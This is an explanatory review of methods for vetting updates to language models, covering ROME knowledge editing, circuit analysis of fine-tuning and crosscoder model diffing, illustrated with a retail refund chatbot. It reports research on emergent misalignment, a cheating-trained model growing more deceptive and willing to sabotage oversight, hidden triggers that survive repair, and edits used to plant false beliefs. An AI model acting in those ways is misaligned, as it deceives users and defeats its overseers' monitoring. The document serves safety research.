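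- *C* summarizes the keys that the layer usually receives. They estimated it from Wikipedia text, by multiplying each key by its own transpose and adding up the results. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ, the transpose, turns a column of numbers into a row. A row times a column gives a single number that measures how much the two overlap.
- *L* is the correction: the gap between the value the researchers want and the value the old weights return, scaled to the right size.

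Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so at this layer the edit always succeeds on its own key. For any other key *q*, the output changes by *L* times (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*q*, so it stays the same only if (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*q* is zero.

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the problem. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, and let *k* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1). The old layer returns (1, 0) for *k*. The overlap of *k* with itself is 1, so *L* = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the rows of *W*′ are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The new layer returns (0, 1) for *k*, as intended. But the edit also makes an unrequested change to the output for the related key (0.6, 0.8). That key overlaps with *k* by 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 × (−1, 1), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

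The purpose of *C* is to limit such damage to keys that come up often. An identity *C* corresponds to a sample of text that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. If the sample also contains (0.6, 0.8) nine times, the same formula gives different weights:

| Key | Output before the edit | After, with *C* the identity | After, with (0.6, 0.8) common in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
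| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |

The output for the common key now barely changes, but the edit alters the output for (0, 1), which it previously left alone. An approver could calculate a row like these for any key, but would not know which customers' messages produce keys that overlap with the edited one, or what the later layers will do with an output of (0, 1.4).

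Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements from their CounterFact dataset, one at a time, into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The false answer became more likely than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% of cases when the prompt was paraphrased. They also tested neighboring subjects that shared the original answer, such as Marseille for an edit about Paris, since both are in France. For these neighbors, the correct answer was more likely than the false one 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted every false statement but reduced the figure for neighbors to 10.3%. In one test on GPT-2 XL, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister, and it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy.

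### Whether the location predicted the result

On average, edits also worked best around the middle layers that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stored facts, and an approver might reasonably have agreed.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the claim that causal tracing shows where GPT-J stores a fact. If it does, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong trace at that layer. Across 652 facts that the model knew, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

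ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there may have been little failure for tracing to predict. But tracing did not help much with paraphrases either. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation there, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues then designed editing tasks that increasingly resembled causal tracing. Even in the closest match, where they trained the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name, tracing added only about 3 points.

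They attribute this to information building up over many layers, which lets a strong edit at one layer override what the others contribute. Causal tracing may correctly show where a fact travels during normal use without showing where to change it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, drew a stronger conclusion from an example in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the whole model for the desired behavior. A successful edit was therefore little or no evidence that the model normally produced the behavior at the edited location. The same caution applies to steering, since a feature that causes forbidden refunds when analysts amplify it may play no part in them otherwise.

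Other researchers have found that the location of an edit can matter if they choose it by a different method. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, restricted their changes to the components that look up a fact. These edits held up better across question formats, resisted attempts to retrain the old information into the model, and had fewer side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons worked better than causal tracing. These results suggest that a better account of the mechanism can help predict how far an edit will spread and how long it will last, which an approver would care about more than where an edit will work. They don't show that causal tracing can predict where an edit will work.

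### Facts that should have changed too

Suppose the edited chatbot correctly states that customers have 14 days to ask for a refund. A customer then asks about a kettle she bought 20 days ago, and the chatbot tells her to send it back for a refund. The developer has changed what the chatbot says the policy is, but not how the chatbot applies it.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested for this kind of failure. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should also change, but its answer about who his mother is should not. Their questions covered logical consequences of the edit, two-step reasoning, other names for the same subject, and facts that should stay the same. To keep the test fair, they counted only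 successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model already knew before the edit.

Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. The models did well when a question used another name for the subject, but much worse on questions about the edit's consequences, especially for famous subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, probably because more facts depend on a popular subject. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures of ROME on GPT-2. The model gave the old answer in 27% of them, and in the rest it either avoided answering or gave a new wrong answer.

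They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on one model and by 29 on another. The models could evidently produce many of the right conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt, but writing it into one layer did not reliably give them the same ability.

Newer methods have not solved this. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than any whose weights Cohen and colleagues edited. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To see whether the model used this fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also argued with it about the claim and used probes to check whether it represented the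 claim the way it represents true ones. AlphaEdit, a leading successor to ROME, performed poorly across these tests. It often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others.

Fine-tuning the model on 40,000 AI-written documents that took the false fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, often led it to apply the fact in unrelated tasks and defend it in debate. AlphaEdit made the most legible change to the weights but produced the least coherent behavior, which is a problem for the mechanism standard. The comparison was somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, since Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into single-sentence edits to use it. Still, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) also describes methods like ROME as unsatisfactory when a task requires reasoning with the edited fact.

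The study also offers some support for white-box evidence. When Slocum and colleagues simply told the model the false fact in a persuasive prompt, the model used it in its work, and a reviewer who looked only at that work might have thought the model believed it. The probes showed that the model represented the claim differently from genuine knowledge. In the harder behavioral tests, the model often gave up the claim when challenged, which is consistent with the probe results.

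### Tests that made edits look better

A reviewer could instead ignore the formula and test whether the edit worked. For several years, researchers who did so reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to fix their wrong answers to questions, then graded the new answers as they would those of any question-answering system. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

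The questions were only slightly harder than those in older benchmarks, so most of the difference came from the testing procedure. In the usual procedure, the tester supplies the correct answer so far and asks the model only for the next word-piece. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with "Pablo", the tester replaces "Pablo" with "Horacio" before asking for the next piece, and the model can still get credit for "Coppola". The tester also stops the model once it has produced as many word-pieces as the correct answer contains. The editing method GRACE scored 98.3% this way and 1.2% when the model wrote its own answers and decided when to stop. Models edited with GRACE often gave the right answer but then kept writing and made errors, which the usual procedure would have cut off.

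Tests for side effects can be just as misleading. One older benchmark checks a single unrelated fact after each edit. Meng and colleagues found that every editing method scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited GPT-2 XL, so fine-tuning one layer looked harmless. When they tested facts about neighboring subjects instead, the same kind of fine-tuning cut accuracy from 78.1% to 40.4%. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) reports that more recent methods also did well on the standard benchmarks but noticeably worse on a broader test of knowledge close to the edited fact.

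### Damage from many small edits

A retailer often changes its prices and policies, so the developer would want to edit the chatbot repeatedly. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made up to 1,000 ROME edits to the same model in sequence. Nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model gradually lost earlier edits, made more mistakes about neighboring subjects, and got worse at ordinary language tasks. It then suddenly became useless after anywhere from about 100 to 1,000 edits. MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, lasted longer, but it also broke down in one series after about 1,400 edits.

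Gupta and colleagues traced each of ROME's sudden collapses to a single edit that would ruin the model even if it were made first. These disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did, so a reviewer with access to the weights could have flagged them without querying the model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, also from 2024, independently described similar collapses.

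The cause turned out to be a programming error. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that ROME's code did not match its published formula. The formula uses the averaged key *k* throughout. In some places the code used another key, *k*₀, which came from the bare prompt without the random passages:

*L* = (*v* − *Wk*₀) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*₀)

In the correct formula, the denominator is always positive because it measures the overlap of a key with itself. The faulty formula uses two different keys, so the denominator can come very close to zero, which makes *L* enormous. The faulty weights still return exactly *v* for *k*₀, so the edit passes a test on the original prompt. An approver could have checked the published mathematics, confirmed that the model gave the new answer, and released a broken model.

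Correcting the code ended the sudden collapses, and *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports rechecking the fix on one edit that had caused a collapse. The gradual damage remained. After 5,000 successive edits with the corrected code, GPT-J still assigned the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 97.9% of cases. But the score for neighboring facts was 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when the researchers made each edit to a fresh copy of the model. In Yang and colleagues' more realistic test, the methods they studied averaged only about 10% success after 1,000 successive edits.

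Barez and colleagues judge that two newer methods, AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, have largely reduced side effects. *ALOE* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their effectiveness on two Llama models in series of up to 1,301 edits. Both stayed effective on a newer Qwen model, but ROME badly damaged unrelated facts there. ALOE's own method succeeded on at least 95.5% of edits and left at least 98.1% of the tested unrelated facts unchanged on all three models. So it would be wrong to treat cumulative damage as an unavoidable result of editing. However, success on the edited facts does not show whether ALOE's edits also carry over to facts that follow from them.

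### Approving an edit

A defender of the mechanism standard can fairly object that knowing which weights changed is not the same as understanding the model. Meng and colleagues knew exactly what they had changed in one layer, but had only a partial theory of how the rest of the model would use it. A complete theory would have predicted the ripple failures and the damage. But the approver has to know whether the theory is complete enough, and ROME's looked convincing in 2022 because it was supported by a causal experiment, a derivation, and edits that worked. Researchers mostly discovered its gaps by asking the edited models more varied questions. The approver of an ordinary fine-tuning update would have much less to support a theory of the change, since training changes far more weights without a formula for what each change should do, and may leave old mechanisms in place.

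Internal evidence was more useful as a reason to stop an edit. The size of a weight change can reveal an edit that would disable the model before anyone tests it. A reviewer may also be able to detect an undisclosed edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how the simple structure of a ROME update can be used to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that changed. Such detection could matter for security, because Barez and colleagues warn that attackers might use precise edits to plant misinformation.

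For the refund edit, asking the chatbot how long customers have to request a refund would tell the approver very little, because the formula is built to produce that answer. The useful tests cover what the formula leaves open. The approver could ask about the kettle from 20 days ago, the warranty period, which should not have changed, and last month's edits. The approver should let the chatbot finish each answer. Comparing the new version with the original model, as well as with the version it replaces, would also be sensible, because if each of 1,000 edits does a little damage, every new version may look almost as good as the last.

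## Circuit analysis of fine-tuned models

Most model updates come from further training rather than direct editing, so researchers have to work out afterwards what an update did inside the model. In circuit analysis, they pick one behavior, find the components that produce it, and check whether training changed those components.

### Finding a circuit and checking it

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, keeps track of objects. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The researchers looked for the responsible circuit in five steps:

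1. They ran the model on an original prompt, with the answer "apple", and on a noise prompt with other objects, box labels and a different question.
2. They ran the original prompt again, but replaced the activations on one path between two components with those from the noise run. This is path patching. The score for a path is (*p*ₚ − *p*ₒ) / *p*ₒ, where *p*ₒ is the original probability of "apple" and *p*ₚ is the probability after patching. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 scores −0.25, which suggests that the path carried something the answer depended on.
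3. They started with the attention heads that act directly on the output, then found the heads that feed those, and kept working backwards. This gave them 90 heads in four groups.
4. They dropped heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72.
5. They replaced the output of every other attention head with its average, so that only the circuit's heads could respond to the prompt, and measured accuracy again. The circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's is its faithfulness.

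The 72 heads scored 66%, the same as the full model, for a faithfulness of 1.00, while random sets of the same size scored almost zero. The researchers left every MLP running, so the heads alone did not produce this score. Faithfulness compares only total scores, so a circuit could reach 1.00 even if it and the full model answered different questions correctly.

To learn what the heads do, the researchers swapped activations between prompts chosen so that each hypothesis predicted a different answer. One prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. Another lists three different boxes and asks about the third. If a head carries the position of the right box, moving its activations from the second prompt to the first should change the answer from "document" to "cross". Two of the four groups of heads mostly behaved this way, so the model apparently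 finds the object by its place in the list. A circuit can pass these checks without being the only valid explanation, as the tiny XOR networks showed.

### The same circuit, strengthened

Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, without adjusting the circuit:

| Model | Further training | Full model's accuracy | Original circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
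|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Arithmetic training improved a skill that seems unrelated to arithmetic, mostly by strengthening the mechanism Llama already had. When the researchers copied the activations of the heads that retrieve the object's name from Goat into Llama, Llama became about as accurate as Goat. The circuits they found in Goat and FLoat each had 175 heads and roughly contained the original 72. The added heads performed the same functions as the original ones.

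A circuit can explain most of a fine-tuned model's performance but less than half of what changed in the update, which is what an approver is reviewing. The original circuit has a faithfulness of 0.89 on Goat, but it accounts for only 7 of the 16 percentage points by which Goat's accuracy rose. The rest of the improvement depends on something outside the circuit. This calculation is rough, since the contributions of different components need not add up.

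*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared the connections in circuits as well as the components. On its tasks, fine-tuning added and deleted connections mainly in the middle layers and barely changed the early layers. The analysis kept only connections in the top 5% by influence, so some of the apparent additions and deletions may reflect only a small change in score. Still, training could rewire a circuit while keeping most of its heads, and calling it "the same circuit" might then mislead an approver.

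### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used small models whose abilities they controlled. They trained one to count letters in artificial strings, with many examples for the letter *a* and very few for *b*, then fine-tuned it to count *b*s. In some runs, they made every fine-tuning string contain exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a*s and adding one.

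The fine-tuned model did well on strings with that pattern and badly on others. It also seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*s. But when the researchers fine-tuned with a low learning rate, which makes small adjustments to the weights at each step, they could restore that ability by deleting 5 to 15 neurons. The model then got worse at its new task. They call such a small, local addition a wrapper. With larger adjustments, fine-tuning sometimes altered the underlying computation too.

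They found something similar in models that write simple stories. They trained models to write stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing them. After 30 steps of retraining to write twists, 44% to 88% of these models' stories had one, compared with 31% for a model that had never learned twists. That model needed about 3,000 steps to reach 81%.

Suppose the retailer fine-tunes its polite chatbot to stop granting forbidden refunds, and the chatbot then passes every test. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that the old tendency may still be there, and they warn that later fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task could remove the wrapper that suppresses it. That risk is a good reason to repeat the refund tests after the next update, but a poor reason to hold back this one, because the weights stay fixed until the developer trains the chatbot again. The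 developer could also retrain a copy on a few examples of forbidden refunds and count the training steps until the old behavior returns. This test requires access to the weights but doesn't require interpreting them.

### Toxic components that training left in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Andrew Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of making models safer. DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The researchers applied it to GPT2-medium, using pairs in which one continuation was toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

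Before the training, they had looked for the MLP units that promote toxic words. The output of an MLP is a sum:

*m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + *m*₃*v*₃ + …

Each *v* is the fixed list of numbers that one unit adds to the activations. Each *m* is how strongly that unit responds, which depends on how well the incoming activations match another fixed list, the unit's key. The researchers trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and selected the 128 units whose *v* was closest in direction to the probe.

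DPO barely changed these units. For every set of weights the researchers compared, the cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers instead shifted the incoming activations so that they matched the toxic units' keys less well. When the researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic units by ten, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. They offer this as an explanation of why people can jailbreak safety-trained models, but their experiment changed the weights, which someone typing prompts cannot do.

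*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested this account more directly in several models by setting only the toxic units to their levels after DPO and leaving everything else unchanged. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction came from other changes. Andrew Lee and colleagues had shown that amplifying the toxic units was enough to undo the training, but that didn't establish that the training had worked by quieting them. Wang and Veitch's warning about successful edits applies here too.

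### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

In those three studies, behavior changed a great deal while much of the underlying mechanism stayed the same. An approver might conclude that fine-tuning is superficial, but emergent misalignment is strong evidence against also concluding that tests on the trained task will catch most of what matters. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful or malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

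In February 2025, Betley and others reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. They published further experiments in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% when they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1.

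Training on secure code did not have this effect. At first sight, training on the same insecure code did not have it either if the user had asked for the code for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the model was learning from the apparent intent behind the answers. The effect also appeared after training on number sequences that often contained figures such as 666 and 911.

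In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and measured each feature's average activation on 44 questions that tend to elicit misconduct, before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice or insecure code. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had grown most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

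The most effective of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role in chats. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed them. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters, including bad ones, from its first round of training. In their account, strengthening a character who gives bad advice is an easy way to fit bad training examples, but the model also picks up the character's other habits.

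Later work broadly supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and, by steering single features, produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before anyone had fine-tuned a misaligned model, which is better evidence that they cause misalignment than finding them afterwards.

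Emergent misalignment resembles the earlier cases in that fine-tuning strengthened something the model already had, but here the result affected answers on almost any subject. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to how widely behavior will change.

### Whether the internal signal came first

Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early warning. They fine-tuned a model on each of several mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

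Each mixture was used to train a separate model. The result shows that the feature responded to a smaller amount of bad data than the behavioral test did. It doesn't show that the feature would rise earlier during a single training run, which a developer would need in order to stop training in time.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested that on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they found directions in the activations for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction, and they trained a monitor to predict the rate of misaligned answers from those seven measurements. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised an alarm by the time that rate passed 6%. Across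 all checkpoints from held-out datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

"At or before" includes runs where the two signals appeared at the same time. The monitor also learned from behavioral scores, and the researchers caution that it may need recalibrating for a new model or training method. Harmless training changed the models too. In two of them, training on math problems shifted the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. For this reason, *Position* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) recommends placebo controls, which check whether a change blamed for bad behavior also appears after harmless training.

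Some internal signals work less well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that changes in the added weights and in the size of training adjustments did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior. In its experiments, emergent misalignment also appeared or disappeared depending on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

Another reading of Wang and colleagues' result at 5% is that the feature wasn't early, because the model may already have been misaligned in ways the test didn't reach. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers also told it to format its answers as Python strings, which made the prompts look more like the insecure examples, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned.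 Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code. These results make a false alarm less likely, but they don't show that the feature had detected this particular problem, because the researchers didn't measure the toxic persona feature and Wang and colleagues used a different mixture.

In a similar case, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test even though the toxic persona feature had become more active. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Here, an approver who trusted the internal signal over the main test would have been right.

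Dubiński and colleagues also cast doubt on whether fine-tuning on good data fully repairs a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues had reduced misalignment to 0.1% by fine-tuning a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and honest chats, the models passed the standard tests and still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the bad data. They found similar behavior in models that were trained on "educational" insecure code and had looked safe in the original experiments.

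Stopping training early might work better. Betley and colleagues thought this was unlikely to work in their runs, because the model was still improving at the coding task after misalignment had begun to grow. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested early stopping on four model families and found that, on average, 93% of task learning came before misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. However, the checkpoints judged safe had only passed an alignment test, so they too could contain hidden triggers.

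Dubiński and colleagues found all this with black-box evidence, but they knew which prompts to try because they knew the training data. Suppose an agent misled the customer about a warranty in 5% of the retailer's old conversations. General questions might reveal nothing. A reviewer who had read the training data, or who had seen a deception feature become more active, would know to ask about warranties.

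### How much a circuit explains

Circuit studies measure how much of one chosen behavior their components account for. The figures vary widely:

| Study | What changed | Components examined | How much they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Better object tracking after arithmetic training | 72 attention heads, with all MLPs running | 88% to 89% of accuracy, but about 40% of the improvement |
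| *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* | Less toxic text after DPO | Toxic units, under 0.05% of all MLP units | 2.5% to 24% of the reduction |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Misaligned answers after training on bad advice | Five attention heads per model | 41% to 75% of misaligned answers |

The last row comes from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, in which Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far the head moved the original model toward misalignment, and three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. The rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial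 model, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Restoring random heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect. The study used only nine test prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Averaging these figures or treating any of them as the share of a whole model that researchers understand would be wrong. Each has a different denominator and leaves out the model's other behaviors. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness and the difficulty of scaling up among the field's open problems, along with the question of when anyone needs mechanistic understanding at all.

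The larger difficulty for a reviewer who has to approve a whole update may be that circuit analysis starts with a behavior someone has already chosen. Prakash and colleagues had already chosen the task about boxes. Analysts could likewise choose the polite chatbot's handling of refunds, find the circuit that applied the refund policy in the old version, and measure how well it works in the new one. That would be useful evidence about refunds, but it would not show the reviewer that the chatbot now gives worse answers to sad customers unless somebody had thought to check.

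Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy because they already knew about the misconduct and had questions that brought it out. They also tried part of the search without those questions, comparing feature strengths only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100 of 2.1 million, and a reviewer could read a hundred labels in an afternoon. But to find out which of those features caused harm, the researchers had to steer the model and check its answers for misconduct, and they don't know how well that step would work for a problem nobody had foreseen.

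## Comparing a model before and after an update

Unlike circuit analysis, model diffing does not require anyone to choose a behavior in advance. Reviewers can use both behavioral and internal methods to diff the same pair of models, so it is the most direct way to compare the two standards. With the polite chatbot, one team could compare replies while another compared activations, and the reviewer could see which team noticed that the chatbot had become less accurate with sad customers.

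Most studies score the methods on models with a planted behavior, one that researchers trained in so that they would know the right answer.

### One set of features for two models

If analysts train a separate SAE on each version of a model, they get two lists of features and no reliable way to match them. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, has one shared set of features for both versions. On each input, a feature has a single strength α but two directions, φ for rebuilding the old model's activations *a* and ψ for rebuilding the new model's activations *b*:

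*a* ≈ *â* = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

*b* ≈ *b̂* = α₁ψ₁ + α₂ψ₂ + α₃ψ₃ + …

If φ has almost no length for some feature, that feature contributes nothing to the old model, and the analysts label it as new. In the original version, researchers train the crosscoder to minimize

‖*a* − *â*‖² + ‖*b* − *b̂*‖² + λ Σ αᵢ(‖φᵢ‖ + ‖ψᵢ‖)

where ‖ ‖ means length. The first two terms measure the errors in rebuilding the activations. The last is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets how much it counts.

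This penalty can make an old feature look new. Suppose a concept always has strength 1 when it appears, and it contributes a length of 0.5 to the old model's activations and 1 to the new model's. If φ has length *s*, the old model's share of the loss is (0.5 − *s*)² + λ*s*. When λ is 1, this is smallest at *s* = 0. The same calculation for the new model gives ψ a length of 0.5. The analysts would report a new feature, although the old model already represented the concept at half the length.

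A crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. The penalty on the shared feature, α(‖φ‖ + ‖ψ‖), equals the total penalty on the two separate ones, α‖φ‖ + α‖ψ‖. The reconstruction errors don't change either, so the only disadvantage of splitting is that it takes up an extra place in the dictionary (the set of features).

Latent scaling is a check for both problems ("latent" is another word for a feature). Analysts take the new direction ψ of a suspect feature and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations *x*:

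β = Σ α(ψ · *x*) / (‖ψ‖² Σ α²)

The sums run over many inputs. The ratio ν is β for the old model divided by β for the new one. It is near 0 for a feature specific to the new model and near 1 for a shared feature. In the example above, β is 1 for the old model and 2 for the new one, so ν is 0.5, which correctly shows that the old model had the concept at half strength.

The researchers who devised this check trained a crosscoder on two versions of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, before and after its training as a chatbot. Thousands of features appeared to exist only in the chatbot, but latent scaling showed that most of them were present in both versions. When the researchers replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, the misidentified ones disappeared. The remaining chatbot-only features included understandable ones for refusing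 requests and for detecting false statements by the user. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly warns that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how researchers trained the dictionary.

BatchTopK did not remove another bias. A shared feature reduces the error for both models but takes up only one place in the dictionary, so the dictionary tends to leave out changes specific to one model. The same researchers therefore trained an SAE directly on the difference *b* − *a*. To compare the methods, they fed the old model's activations into the chatbot's later layers, added the difference each method captured, and measured how much closer the next-word predictions came to the chatbot's. The part of the difference that the crosscoder captured closed 60% of the gap, and so did the part it missed. The SAE trained on differences closed 88%. A reviewer who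 saw only the crosscoder's list of new features could therefore miss much of what makes the chatbot behave differently.

### Crosscoders built to find differences

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject usually changes activations only slightly, so an ordinary crosscoder can ignore the change and still have a low error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that concerns only the difference:

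‖(*b* − *a*) − Σ αᵢ(ψᵢ − φᵢ)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of features reserved for changes, so the shared features cannot account for the difference. The researchers also had each version of the model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both versions on all the answers, which made the effects of fine-tuning more prominent in the data.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion weights and planted behaviors such as believing false facts, giving reckless financial advice, hiding a secret word and loving cats. For each model, it examined the three features most strongly associated with the updated version. A method succeeded on a model if steering with one of these features, together with the texts on which the feature was strongest, pointed to the planted behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier design with reserved features on six,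 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on four. The standard for success was somewhat generous, because the cat-loving model counted even though steering it had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about animals.

The other methods' failures are misses, although Kassem and colleagues call them "false positives". A false positive would be a feature that wrongly suggested a change. To test for those, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and measured each feature's lean toward one copy, on a scale where 0.5 means no lean. Every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations. The polite chatbot would have many real changes, most of them harmless. A harmless update, like the placebo controls that Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend, would better test whether the method raises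 false alarms.

A retailer might also replace its chatbot with one built on another company's model. Anthropic designed its diff tool for this harder case, in which the two models have different architectures. The tool, described in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), divides the dictionary into three parts: features for both models, features only for the first and features only for the second. In the last two parts, the tool fixes the other model's direction at zero. This leaves room for real differences, but it also makes every feature in the "new only" part new by definition. The old model might still have the same concept under another feature, so analysts need to check.

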